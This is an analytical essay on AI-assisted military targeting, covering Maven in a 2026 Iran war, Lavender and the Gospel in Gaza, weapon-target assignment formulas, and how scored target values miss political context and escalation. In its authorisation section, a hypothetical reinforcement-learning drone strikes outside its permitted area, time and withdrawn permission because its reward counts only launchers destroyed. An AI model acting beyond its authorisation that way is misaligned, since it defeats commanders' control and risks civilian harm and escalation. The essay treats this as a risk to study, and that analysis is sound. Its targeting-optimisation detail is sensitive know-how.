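# Learned targeting systems, machine-scored strategic value and the risk of escalation

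## How targets are found, authorised and attacked

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In the first 24 hours US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence, marks possible targets and proposes ways to attack them. That was ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), and one hit a girls' school in the city of Minab.

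Targeting means choosing what to attack and in what order, and matching each target with a weapon or some other response. Several armed forces now do part of this with learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. Press reports describe such systems in Israel's war in Gaza, in Ukraine and in Iran. In most of these cases an officer approves what the software proposes.

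### The targeting cycle

The standard US description of targeting is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual that divides the work into six phases. Staffs repeat the phases continually and often work on several at once. The phases are easier to follow with an invented case, in which an enemy is firing ballistic missiles at merchant ships and a US commander has to stop it.

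The commander begins by setting aims and giving guidance on which kinds of target take priority, which actions are allowed, which targets are urgent enough to divert aircraft from other work, and who may approve the target list. Learned systems do little at this stage. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe AI support here as "more of an aspiration than an actuality", though they add that AI-assisted wargames may indirectly shape a commander's aims.

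In the second phase, target development, analysts divide the enemy's missile force into launch vehicles, resupply trucks, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and the roads between them. They work out which parts the enemy needs most and which are easiest to break. Each candidate target gets an electronic folder. Intelligence agencies may vet the doubtful ones. A board then validates each candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when forces may shoot). Valid targets go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on using cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list.

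Maven does much of its work in this phase. In 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, connected its version to 179 data sources. The platform puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models search the live imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Automated search is attractive because of the volume of imagery. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures.

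Units and agencies then nominate targets, and the staff merges the nominations into one prioritised list, with a cut line where it expects aircraft and munitions to run out. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven's users can now ask for lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the software rank them by strategic importance. CSIS describes only an algorithm that ranks the aircraft and weapons available for a given strike, not the targets themselves. Neither source explains what goes into a ranking by strategic importance.

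The third phase matches weapons to targets. Specialists calculate the type and number of munitions needed to do the required damage and estimate the harm to civilians. They are also supposed to consider wider consequences, such as diplomatic ones. They rule out some pairings immediately, for example when a bomb could destroy a launcher but the commander has no authority to use it in the country where the launcher is located. In Maven, a user can compare the available aircraft or missile units by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software also generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and choice of munition.

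The commander then approves, rejects or changes the draft target list. If the likely civilian harm exceeds a set limit, or the political consequences could be serious, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid using a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone to decide on strikes that may kill civilians.

Units plan the attack in the fifth phase. They have to confirm the target's identity and check that attacking it still serves the commander's aims, since a launcher may have moved or a plan may have changed. Before Maven, staff moved each detection manually from one program to the next. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief puts the number of systems Maven replaced at "six, eight, ten". A user can now select a target, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the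 platform.

In the last phase, assessment, the attacking force determines what the strike damaged, whether the damage had the intended effect, and whether to attack again. Klare writes that Maven can go through damage reports and produce fresh target lists within minutes. This speeds up assessment, but only of what damage reports can show. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. O'Connor notes that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The danger is an old one, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* uses the term "target servicing" for matching weapons to a list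 without regard to the commander's aims.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

Deliberate targeting covers targets that a staff has time to put into the plan. Dynamic targeting covers those that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. It compresses the work into six steps: find, fix (establish exactly what and where the target is), track, target (choose a weapon, check the restrictions, get approval), engage and assess. A launcher that leaves its shelter at noon is a typical dynamic target, although the U.S. Air Force warns against assuming that deliberate targeting is for fixed targets and dynamic targeting for moving ones.

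The same standards of intelligence apply to both, but the Joint Chiefs accept that a staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. If a single aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, its crew can complete most of the steps with a much shorter approval process. The manual recommends giving lower headquarters authority over urgent targets, because they can act faster, but it requires approval at the top for politically sensitive ones. These rules conflict when a target is both urgent and politically sensitive, such as a missile site among houses that is about to fire.

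Regional commands keep target databases in peacetime, so strikes on the opening day of a war can draw on folders that analysts prepared long before. Some of the thousand strikes on 28 February may therefore have hit targets that were found and judged earlier. The weeks that followed are better evidence of tempo. By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes on average.

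### From drone video to a general platform

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place and became the main contractor. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm there. The platform still grew, and a 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill,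 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Late in 2024 the platform gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, says that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, draft courses of action and find patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections. It is hard to say how much they speed up targeting. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made it five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS has firmer evidence for the platform as a whole, though it predates the language model and comes from exercises, which are less demanding than war. In those exercises, held in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had drawn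 on more than 2,000.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By September officials planned to move all classified work to other models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had already happened and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

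### Rules, classifiers, rewards and language

Many targeting systems do not learn. Aegis, which defends US Navy ships, and Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, follow rules that programmers wrote, such as treating an object as a threat if it has a certain speed and heading. Both have been in service for decades and can fire without a person triggering each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that engineers can trace the cause when such a system fails.

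Engineers train a learned classifier, like the computer vision in Maven, on examples instead of giving it such a list of conditions. They show it a large set of images that people have labelled and adjust its internal numbers until its labels match. It then labels images that nobody has looked at. Its accuracy depends on how closely those images resemble the training images. The advocacy group gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany.

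Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and receives points according to the result. Over many rounds, training strengthens the behaviour that earns more points. An air-combat program might gain a point for each aircraft it shoots down and lose one for each hit it takes. Nobody specifies the tactics, so the method can find manoeuvres that no pilot would have thought of, but it can also find ways to score that its designers did not want.

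Developers train a language-model planner to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then usually refine it with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other software rate highly. Given a situation report, the model can write a plan of attack and give reasons for it. The reasons may be good, but the training rewarded fluent prose first, so an officer cannot tell from the prose alone whether they are.

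### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system, such as Maven, proposes or ranks targets or plans, and a person decides. This distinction doesn't depend on AI, since some definitions of autonomous weapons include landmines. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that autonomous weapons operate only when the attack is under way, while decision support can influence nearly every phase, including which targets a commander gets to see.

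The same system can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. Patriot has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target that the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. The hardware is the same in both, so changing a setting moves Patriot from one category to the other. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements as well as the machine. This complicates rules that depend on the category, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The distinction can also blur without a change of setting. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, worries that approval of Maven's proposals could become "a mere formality", in which case a decision-support system would behave much like an autonomous weapon, even though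 a person still approved its proposals.

### Authorisation, objective and escalation

Authorisation is permission to attack, given by a responsible person who can withdraw it. It limits the target, place, time, means and purpose of the attack. The objective of a learned system is the quantity that its makers trained or set it to maximise or minimise, such as labelling mistakes for a classifier or points for a system that learned by reinforcement. Military manuals use "objective" for what the commander wants to achieve, which is better called an aim because it can differ from the system's objective.

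Suppose the commander in the shipping case sends out an armed drone and authorises it to attack missile launchers in one valley, until six in the evening, with a small warhead, to stop the fire on the ships. Its software was trained by reinforcement learning, with one point for each launcher destroyed. At noon the drone fires at a launcher in the valley and misses, so it earns nothing for an authorised attack. At twenty past six it follows another launcher over the ridge and destroys it, earning a point for an attack outside the permitted area and time. If instead the enemy agrees to talks at two o'clock and the commander withdraws all permission to attack, destroying a launcher in the valley would still earn a point, because the score does not take the talks into account.

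An attack can satisfy both the authorisation and the objective and still not achieve what the commander wanted. The drone destroys its launchers in the valley before six, but the ships stay under fire because the enemy brings up spares. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a mission in conventional operations can hit the right target at the right time without achieving its purpose.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It is vertical when the fighting becomes more intense, through heavier weapons or a new class of target, and horizontal when it spreads to new places or parties. Escalation can also be classified by intent. Suppose the ridge is the border of a neutral country. The escalation is deliberate if the commander sends the drone across to raise the pressure. It is inadvertent if the commander orders what seems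 to be a routine strike on launchers in the valley, but the enemy sees an attack on its nuclear forces because those launchers can also carry nuclear missiles. It is accidental if the drone crosses the ridge without anyone in command having chosen that, whether because of a faulty map or a score that counted launchers on both sides of the border.

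## Target value as a number

The drone in the shipping case earned one point for each launcher, regardless of which one it was. But a staff with more targets than weapons has to compare different kinds of targets, such as a launcher and a fuel store, and software can do this only if each target has a number. This number, the target value, measures how much destroying one target is worth compared with destroying the others.

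### High-value and high-payoff targets

US Army doctrine first defines target value without numbers. A high-value target is something the enemy commander needs to carry out a mission. A high-payoff target is a high-value target whose loss would help one's own plan succeed. Staffs find high-value targets by studying how the enemy is likely to fight, and high-payoff targets by wargaming their own plan against that enemy.

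A target's value depends on the plan as well as on the target itself. Suppose the US plan in the shipping case is to get one convoy past the coast within two weeks. The launchers near the coast are high-payoff targets. The factory that builds the missiles is a high-value target, because the enemy cannot keep firing for long without it, but bombing it would not protect this convoy if the enemy has already stockpiled plenty of missiles. If the plan changes to keeping the strait open for a year, the factory moves up the list, although nothing about the factory has changed.

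Doctrine produces an ordered list of targets. A planner can use the order to decide what to attack first, but not to decide between firing a second missile at a launcher and a first missile at a fuel store. That choice depends on how much more the launcher is worth, which is often very hard to measure. For example, supplies reaching the front have decided battles, but nobody has a good way to quantify their effect.

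### The weapon-target assignment problem

The standard mathematical treatment is the weapon-target assignment problem. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* traces its basic form to Manne in 1958. The basic form is a problem of defence, in which a known number of missiles is coming in, the defender has a limited number of interceptors, and there is a single exchange of fire. The same mathematics works for an attacker choosing what to bomb. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write it like this:

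$$\min_{x_{ij}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{M} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

There are $M$ weapons, numbered $i$, and $N$ targets, numbered $j$. Target $j$ has value $V_j$, and weapon $i$ destroys it with probability $p_{ij}$ when fired at it. The decision variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ is assigned to target $j$ and 0 otherwise. A weapon assigned elsewhere contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. If each weapon hits or misses independently, the product is the probability that target $j$ survives everything fired at it. Multiplying by $V_j$ gives the target's expected surviving value, and the best plan minimizes the total across all targets.

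Take two missiles, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying whatever it is fired at. Target A is a launcher with a value of 10 and target B is a fuel store with a value of 6. With one missile on each, each target has a 0.3 chance of surviving, which leaves 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. With both on the launcher, its chance of survival falls to 0.09, but the fuel store is untouched, which leaves 0.9 + 6 = 6.9. The plan with one missile on each is better. It stops being better if the fuel store is worth only 2:

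| Plan | Value left if B is worth 6 | Value left if B is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One missile on each | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Both on A | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Both on B | 10.54 | 10.18 |

The better target for the second missile switches from the launcher to the fuel store when the fuel store's value rises above 3. Once one missile is on its way to the launcher, a second one there removes another 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1 of expected value. Sending it to the fuel store removes 0.7 times the fuel store's value, which is less than 2.1 whenever that value is below 3.

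The launcher gets one missile if someone rated the fuel store at 3.5, and two if they rated it at 2.5. Engineers can check the 0.7 by firing missiles on a test range, but they have no such test for the 6. The program calculates the best plan from whatever values it is given, sensible or not. Only the ratios between the values matter, so multiplying them all by a hundred would produce the same plan.

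The formula also assumes that the value of destroying several targets is the sum of their separate values. This fails for two radars that cover the same stretch of sky, because destroying one achieves little while destroying both opens a gap. The version above must also assign every weapon to a target, so the program cannot produce a plan that holds one back.

With two missiles and two targets there are only four plans to compare, but with ten of each there are ten billion. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Pytlak and colleagues report that the original form takes at least several tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets, while newer methods can handle more than 10,000 of each. These methods calculate how much of a target's value each possible salvo would leave, start from a small set of salvos, and add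 another only if it would improve the plan. Pytlak and colleagues extend this to targets that appear at random over time by planning several stages ahead and replanning as the situation changes. All of this makes the search faster, but $V_j$ is still an input, as in the basic problem.

### Where the values come from

The simplest source of target values is a table. A staff officer might assign 10 to a launcher and 6 to a fuel store, and anyone who disagrees can see those values and challenge them.

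In air defence, other software often supplies the number. Pytlak and colleagues describe two steps. The first estimates how likely each incoming object is to hit a protected site, based on its type, distance, trajectory and past behaviour. The second picks out the most threatening objects if there are too many to stop. Values are easier to justify in defence than in an attack, because stopping a missile headed for a ship is worth roughly the damage it would have done, whereas the value of destroying a launcher depends on what the enemy does next.

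A program could also infer values from past decisions. If a staff sent both missiles at the launcher, it behaved as though the fuel store was worth less than 3 on a scale where the launcher is worth 10. A program could estimate a whole table of values from thousands of such decisions, but the table would reflect what earlier staffs wanted in earlier wars and would include their mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, designers set the target values in the reward. They might give ten points for a launcher and six for a fuel store, and training then shapes the system's behaviour around those points. If an officer later decides that the fuel store is worth two, somebody has to retrain the system, unless the designers also made the values an input.

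Who sets the values matters more when many weapons share them. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) divides the calculation among separate units, such as drones, with no central computer. Each unit has data only on its own weapons and their chances against the targets it can detect. For each target, the whole network shares only an identification number and a weight "representing its strategic importance". Units then bid for targets according to how much surviving value they would remove. In the example above, the first drone would bid 7 for the launcher. The second could remove only 2.1 more there but 4.2 at the fuel store, so it would bid for the fuel store. If the shared weight for a target is wrong, every drone in the network uses that wrong value when it bids.

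Their version allows a unit to hold fire because it counts the cost of each weapon. If a missile costs 2.5 on the same scale and the fuel store is worth only 2, a second shot is not worth taking. But the weights cannot be negative, so a target that the commander would be better off leaving alone can score no lower than zero, the same as an empty field. Mammadov and colleagues write in their introduction that better assignment algorithms reduce collateral damage and help to prevent inadvertent escalation. Their objective contains only the value of the surviving targets and the cost of the weapons, so any such benefit would have to come from elsewhere, such as the people who set the weights.

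### Assignment by learned systems and language models

Researchers have tried to eliminate hand-set weights. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center studied interceptors that defend sites against incoming threats. A conventional program scores each pairing of interceptor and threat by a weighted sum of distance, relative speed, threat level and relevance to the mission, such as closeness to a defended site. Someone has to tune the four weights, and Autenrieb and Ostermann call them brittle because weights that suit one scenario fail in another.

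Autenrieb and Ostermann replaced the weighted sum with a language model. At set moments in a simulated engagement, software writes the positions, speeds and priorities into a prompt. The model returns a list assigning interceptors to threats, and an ordinary guidance law steers the interceptors until the next round. Autenrieb and Ostermann report more consistent assignments, with less switching between targets, and better attention to mission priorities. The simulations are of defence, where the aim is clear, so they are weak evidence about choosing what to attack. Autenrieb and Ostermann also see promise in reinforcement learning for this problem, but think that its opacity and need for large amounts of training data limit its use where safety is critical.

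The language model still receives priorities from outside, but it now makes the trade-offs between them without producing a figure that an officer could read and dispute. An outsider can estimate a target's value to the model only by experiment, for example by changing the description of the fuel store until the model assigns its second missile to a different target.

### Maven's ranking of targets in Iran

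The claim that software ranked targets in the Iran war goes back to a Washington Post story of early March 2026. In the passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets during planning, gave their coordinates and "prioritized those targets according to importance". The Post attributed this to two people. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a partial reprint in The News International, cites three people for the broader statement that Maven was helping to prioritise targets during the operations. Klare later wrote of ranking by strategic importance but names no separate source.

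The language model has a smaller role in other reports. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) draws on Shashank Joshi of The Economist and describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other models. The accounts are compatible if an older part of Maven did the ranking and Claude only passed on the request and the result, but the public evidence doesn't show whether that is what happened.

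None of these reports explains what "importance" meant, though the definition would have affected the ranking. The New York Times notes that President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, while the Defense Intelligence Agency had long concentrated on Iran's missiles. A missile depot might rank above a frigate under the agency's priorities but below it under the president's.

Joshi describes the staff work between the ranking and the strikes. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, and a planning directorate turns the target database into a war plan before anyone issues orders to aircrews. Yet Joshi saw no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. Steven Feldstein, the former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If that is right, Maven speeds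 up the search for things the enemy needs and leaves people to make the harder judgement of what striking them would achieve.

### Lavender's score

There is a much more detailed account of scoring from Israel's war in Gaza, though most of it comes from anonymous officers. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said a program named Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

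Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred that the program probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, based on a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, and a book by the unit's commander. This method labels only the people whom the military already suspects. The program then looks for features the suspects share and rates everyone else by how closely they match. The book's examples of such features include sharing a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Many civilians do the same in a war. One of +972's sources said that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers, which made the program more likely to pick out civilians.

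Officers turn ratings into targets by choosing a threshold. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that superiors constantly pressed for more targets, and that when targets ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. said the list peaked at 37,000 people and that its length depended on where the army set the threshold. When the army used a broader definition of an operative, police and civil defence workers started to appear on the list.

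About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. It then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The real figure could be higher, because the sample measured accuracy at one threshold, and lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely. B. reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force bombed him there.

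### Probability of membership and value by rank

Lavender's rating is the probability that a person is a militant, which is different from his value as a target. Suppose a suspected driver in Hamas's armed wing has a rating of 95 and a suspected brigade commander has a rating of 60. If the army values a driver at 1 and a commander at 50, the expected values are 0.95 and 30, but sorting by rating would put the driver first. The expected values also count killing a non-militant as zero rather than as a harm, and there is a 40% chance that the suspected commander is not a militant.

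In the officers' account, the army set the value of targets by policy before it used an automated list. Before the war, its policy was to bomb only senior commanders at home, and analysts could investigate them one at a time. After 7 October, it extended this policy to every member of Hamas's armed wing, including junior fighters. That produced far more names than analysts could handle, so the army turned to Lavender to automate the list.

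Rank then determined how many civilians the army would accept killing. Two sources said the limit in the first weeks was 15 or 20 for each junior operative, and that the army several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill a battalion or brigade commander. One source put the figure for Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, at about 300. B. said the limit for junior operatives fell to five after the first week and later rose again. Because these are upper limits, they don't give a target's exact value, but they show how much more the army thought a commander was worth than a junior operative.

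RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that the United States used a similar "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" in Iraq and Afghanistan. The reported American values were far lower. General Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against Islamic State, put the value at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

Low value also affected the choice of weapon. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, and one explained that "you don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". Mammadov and colleagues' formula contains the same trade-off, because a target of little value justifies only a cheap weapon. The formula has no term for harm to the families inside the houses that these bombs destroyed.

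### The Gospel

The Gospel produces lists of buildings and other structures, whereas Lavender marks people. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, lists the Gospel's categories as military targets, underground targets such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Their value depends on a theory about how civilians will react to bombing, which surveillance of the buildings cannot confirm.

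Less is public about how the Gospel works, though Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses positive-unlabelled learning too. A review of the 2021 war in Gaza found that the military had thrown away intelligence on sites that analysts had examined and rejected, so the system had examples of targets but not of non-targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the system produced 100 targets a day in that war, compared with 50 per year previously. According to another account, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in the whole war came from the Gospel, so the daily figure probably reflects how many targets the system listed more than how many Israel used.

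### The Israeli military's denials

The IDF, Israel's military, rejects much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify each target. It also denied deciding how much civilian harm to accept by category of target, saying its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected harm for each one.

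The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's lecture. According to +972, the officer described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and told the audience, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The officer also stressed that people make the final decision.

A later New York Times investigation supports the reported allowance for civilian deaths. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* summarises the newspaper's finding that, within hours of the 7 October attack, the military began to allow a strike on a relatively low-level Hamas target to harm as many as 20 civilians. Country News reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and that the military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but insisted that its methods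 were lawful.

The 10% error rate and the 20-second checks come from the officers +972 interviewed, whose accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army began to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale at about that point. If E. is right, the lists may have driven the bombing for a much shorter time than one would infer from the figure of 37,000. RUSI considers the facts still contested and doubts that anyone can fully check them unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

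## Political conditions that a value score can miss

The value of a strike depends partly on political conditions, meaning the aims, limits, negotiations, alliances and perceptions that determine what the strike means to each side. A target value that an officer set correctly on Monday can therefore be badly wrong by Thursday, even if nothing has happened to the target. A fixed number can misstate a strike's value for four reasons. The value changes over time, and it depends on how the adversary interprets the strike, on which other strikes accompany it, and on war aims that leaders often leave vague or dispute among themselves.

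### Timing

Take the example of two missiles and two targets again, but put a government building in place of the launcher. Target A still has a military value of 10, because the enemy runs its missile campaign from there, and target B is still a fuel store worth 6. The building also houses the officials who could order a ceasefire. When talks begin, destroying it would remove the people with whom the attacker hopes to reach an agreement. Suppose the attacker's government puts that cost at 12. The net value of A falls to −2, and the assignment formula gives a different answer:

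| Plan | Value left without talks (A = 10) | Value left during talks (A = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| One missile on each | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Both on A | 6.9 | 5.82 |
| Both on B | 10.54 | −1.46 |

During the talks, the best plan is to fire both missiles at the fuel store, because this leaves the lowest total. If the talks fail, the penalty of 12 no longer applies, the building's value returns to 10, and the best plan is to fire one missile at each target. A program that kept the value at 10 throughout would fire at the building during the talks, with a 0.7 chance of destroying it.

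The penalty subtracted from the building's value doesn't have to be precise. The software assigns the building a missile only if its net value is above 1.8, so any penalty over 8.2 spares it and leads to the same plan. But somebody has to enter the penalty before the software makes the plan. That can be difficult, because governments often keep talks secret, even from the staff who maintain the target values.

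### How the adversary reads a strike

The enemy might see the destruction of the building as an attempt to overthrow its government, as pressure to hurry the talks, or as a mistake. The same damage would have different consequences depending on which interpretation the enemy chose. Suppose the attacker's government values a ceasefire at 30 and thinks there is a 40% chance that the enemy would respond by abandoning the talks. Multiplying these is one way to arrive at the cost of 12. If a mediator then reports that the enemy badly needs a deal, and the government lowers its estimate to 20%, the cost falls to 6. The building is then worth 4 again and is assigned a missile.

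Satellite pictures that confirm a building is standing can't show how the enemy's cabinet would interpret its loss. Analysts can study the enemy's statements and its responses to earlier strikes, though there may be few of these, and the enemy has reasons to exaggerate its resolve. The enemy's interpretation also depends on what the attacker has said and done elsewhere, so two countries could bomb the same building and get different reactions. Allies will also interpret the strike for themselves, and a neighbour could stop the attacker from using its airfields even if the enemy tolerates the strike.

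### Combinations of strikes

Suppose the enemy has three fuel stores, and destroying each one is worth 5 to the attacker. The enemy would tolerate losing one or two, but it would treat the loss of all three as an attack on its economy and widen the war, which the attacker values at −20. One strike is worth 5, two are worth 10, and three are worth 15 − 20 = −5.

No set of separate values can reproduce this pattern. Destroying any one store is worth 5, so each must have a value of 5, and the three add up to 15. The assignment formula adds values in this way, so the program would attack all three if it had enough missiles. If a planner lowers the values until they add up to −5, each store is worth about −1.7, and the program would not strike even one.

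Planners can avoid the problem by adding a rule that no plan may hit more than two stores. The rule is easy to write, but planners have to know the limit, and even the enemy may not know it until the third store is destroyed. Allies also have to keep a shared count, because if one of them has already destroyed a store, the attacker's second strike crosses the limit. The distributed method for drones described earlier has a similar weakness, because the drones share one weight per target and no information about combinations. Three drones could therefore each destroy one store and together exceed the limit. Valuing every combination in advance is impractical, since 20 targets allow more than a million.

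### Unclear or disputed war aims

So far the example has assumed a single, known war aim. Suppose instead that one minister wants the missile fire to stop and needs the officials alive to agree to it, while a second wants the enemy's government to fall. The building is worth −2 to the first minister and 10 to the second. Staff who averaged the two would enter 4, but any value above 1.8 sends a missile to the building. Because the strike either happens or it doesn't, the averaged value produces the same plan the second minister would have chosen.

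Vague aims can have the same effect without an open dispute. In the Iran war, whoever assigned the values had to favour either the navy, which was the president's priority, or missiles, which were the Defense Intelligence Agency's. Using a language model doesn't avoid the choice, since such models behave differently in wargames when given different goals.

### Objectives that leave something out

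People care about the ceasefire in the example, but the score of 10 omits it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. A robot receives a proxy, which is a score that covers only some of the attributes, and raises that score step by step as far as limited resources allow.

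In an invented case, a commander wants both damage to the enemy's missile force, $x$, and good prospects for a ceasefire, $y$, so the true utility is $x + y$. Resources and circumstances limit the combinations to $y \le 10 - x^2/4$, which means that each further unit of damage lowers the best achievable ceasefire prospects by more than the last. The robot's score counts only $x$.

| Damage, $x$ | Ceasefire prospects, $y$ | True utility, $x + y$ |
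|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | −6 | 2 |
| 10 | −15 | −5 |

The commander gains at first, so the score would appear to work early on. Past a damage of 2, further damage makes the outcome worse while the score keeps rising. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a model has no means of distinguishing its proxy from the task the proxy stands for, so the software gives no warning. The loss is unlimited if $y$ has no lower bound. If $y$ could not go below zero, the robot would stop at a damage of about 6.3, with a true utility of 6.3.

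The theorem generalises this. Let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that a state $s$ is feasible and let $U(s)$ be its true utility. The condition is that the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact for every utility level $u$. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility down to any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for every optimisation method and for every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that without the condition some proxy escapes the guarantee.

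This applies to targeting only if the assumptions hold. One assumption is that gains in what the score measures come at the expense of what it omits, which may not be true early in a campaign. Destroying an isolated launcher might do no political harm, or might even push the enemy towards talks. A trade-off is more likely as a staff works down its list and reaches targets in cities, near borders or next to something the enemy considers off limits. Another assumption is that what the score omits can fall a long way, which is true of relations with an enemy that could turn a limited war into a general one.

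The theorem also assumes that one fixed score is optimised indefinitely. A single strike list doesn't meet this assumption, because the staff runs out of missiles and a commander reviews the plan. A campaign of several months in which the same values generate each new list comes closer. Even then, the theorem establishes only where the process ends, so a commander can't use it to work out whether the losses begin with the tenth strike or the ten-thousandth.

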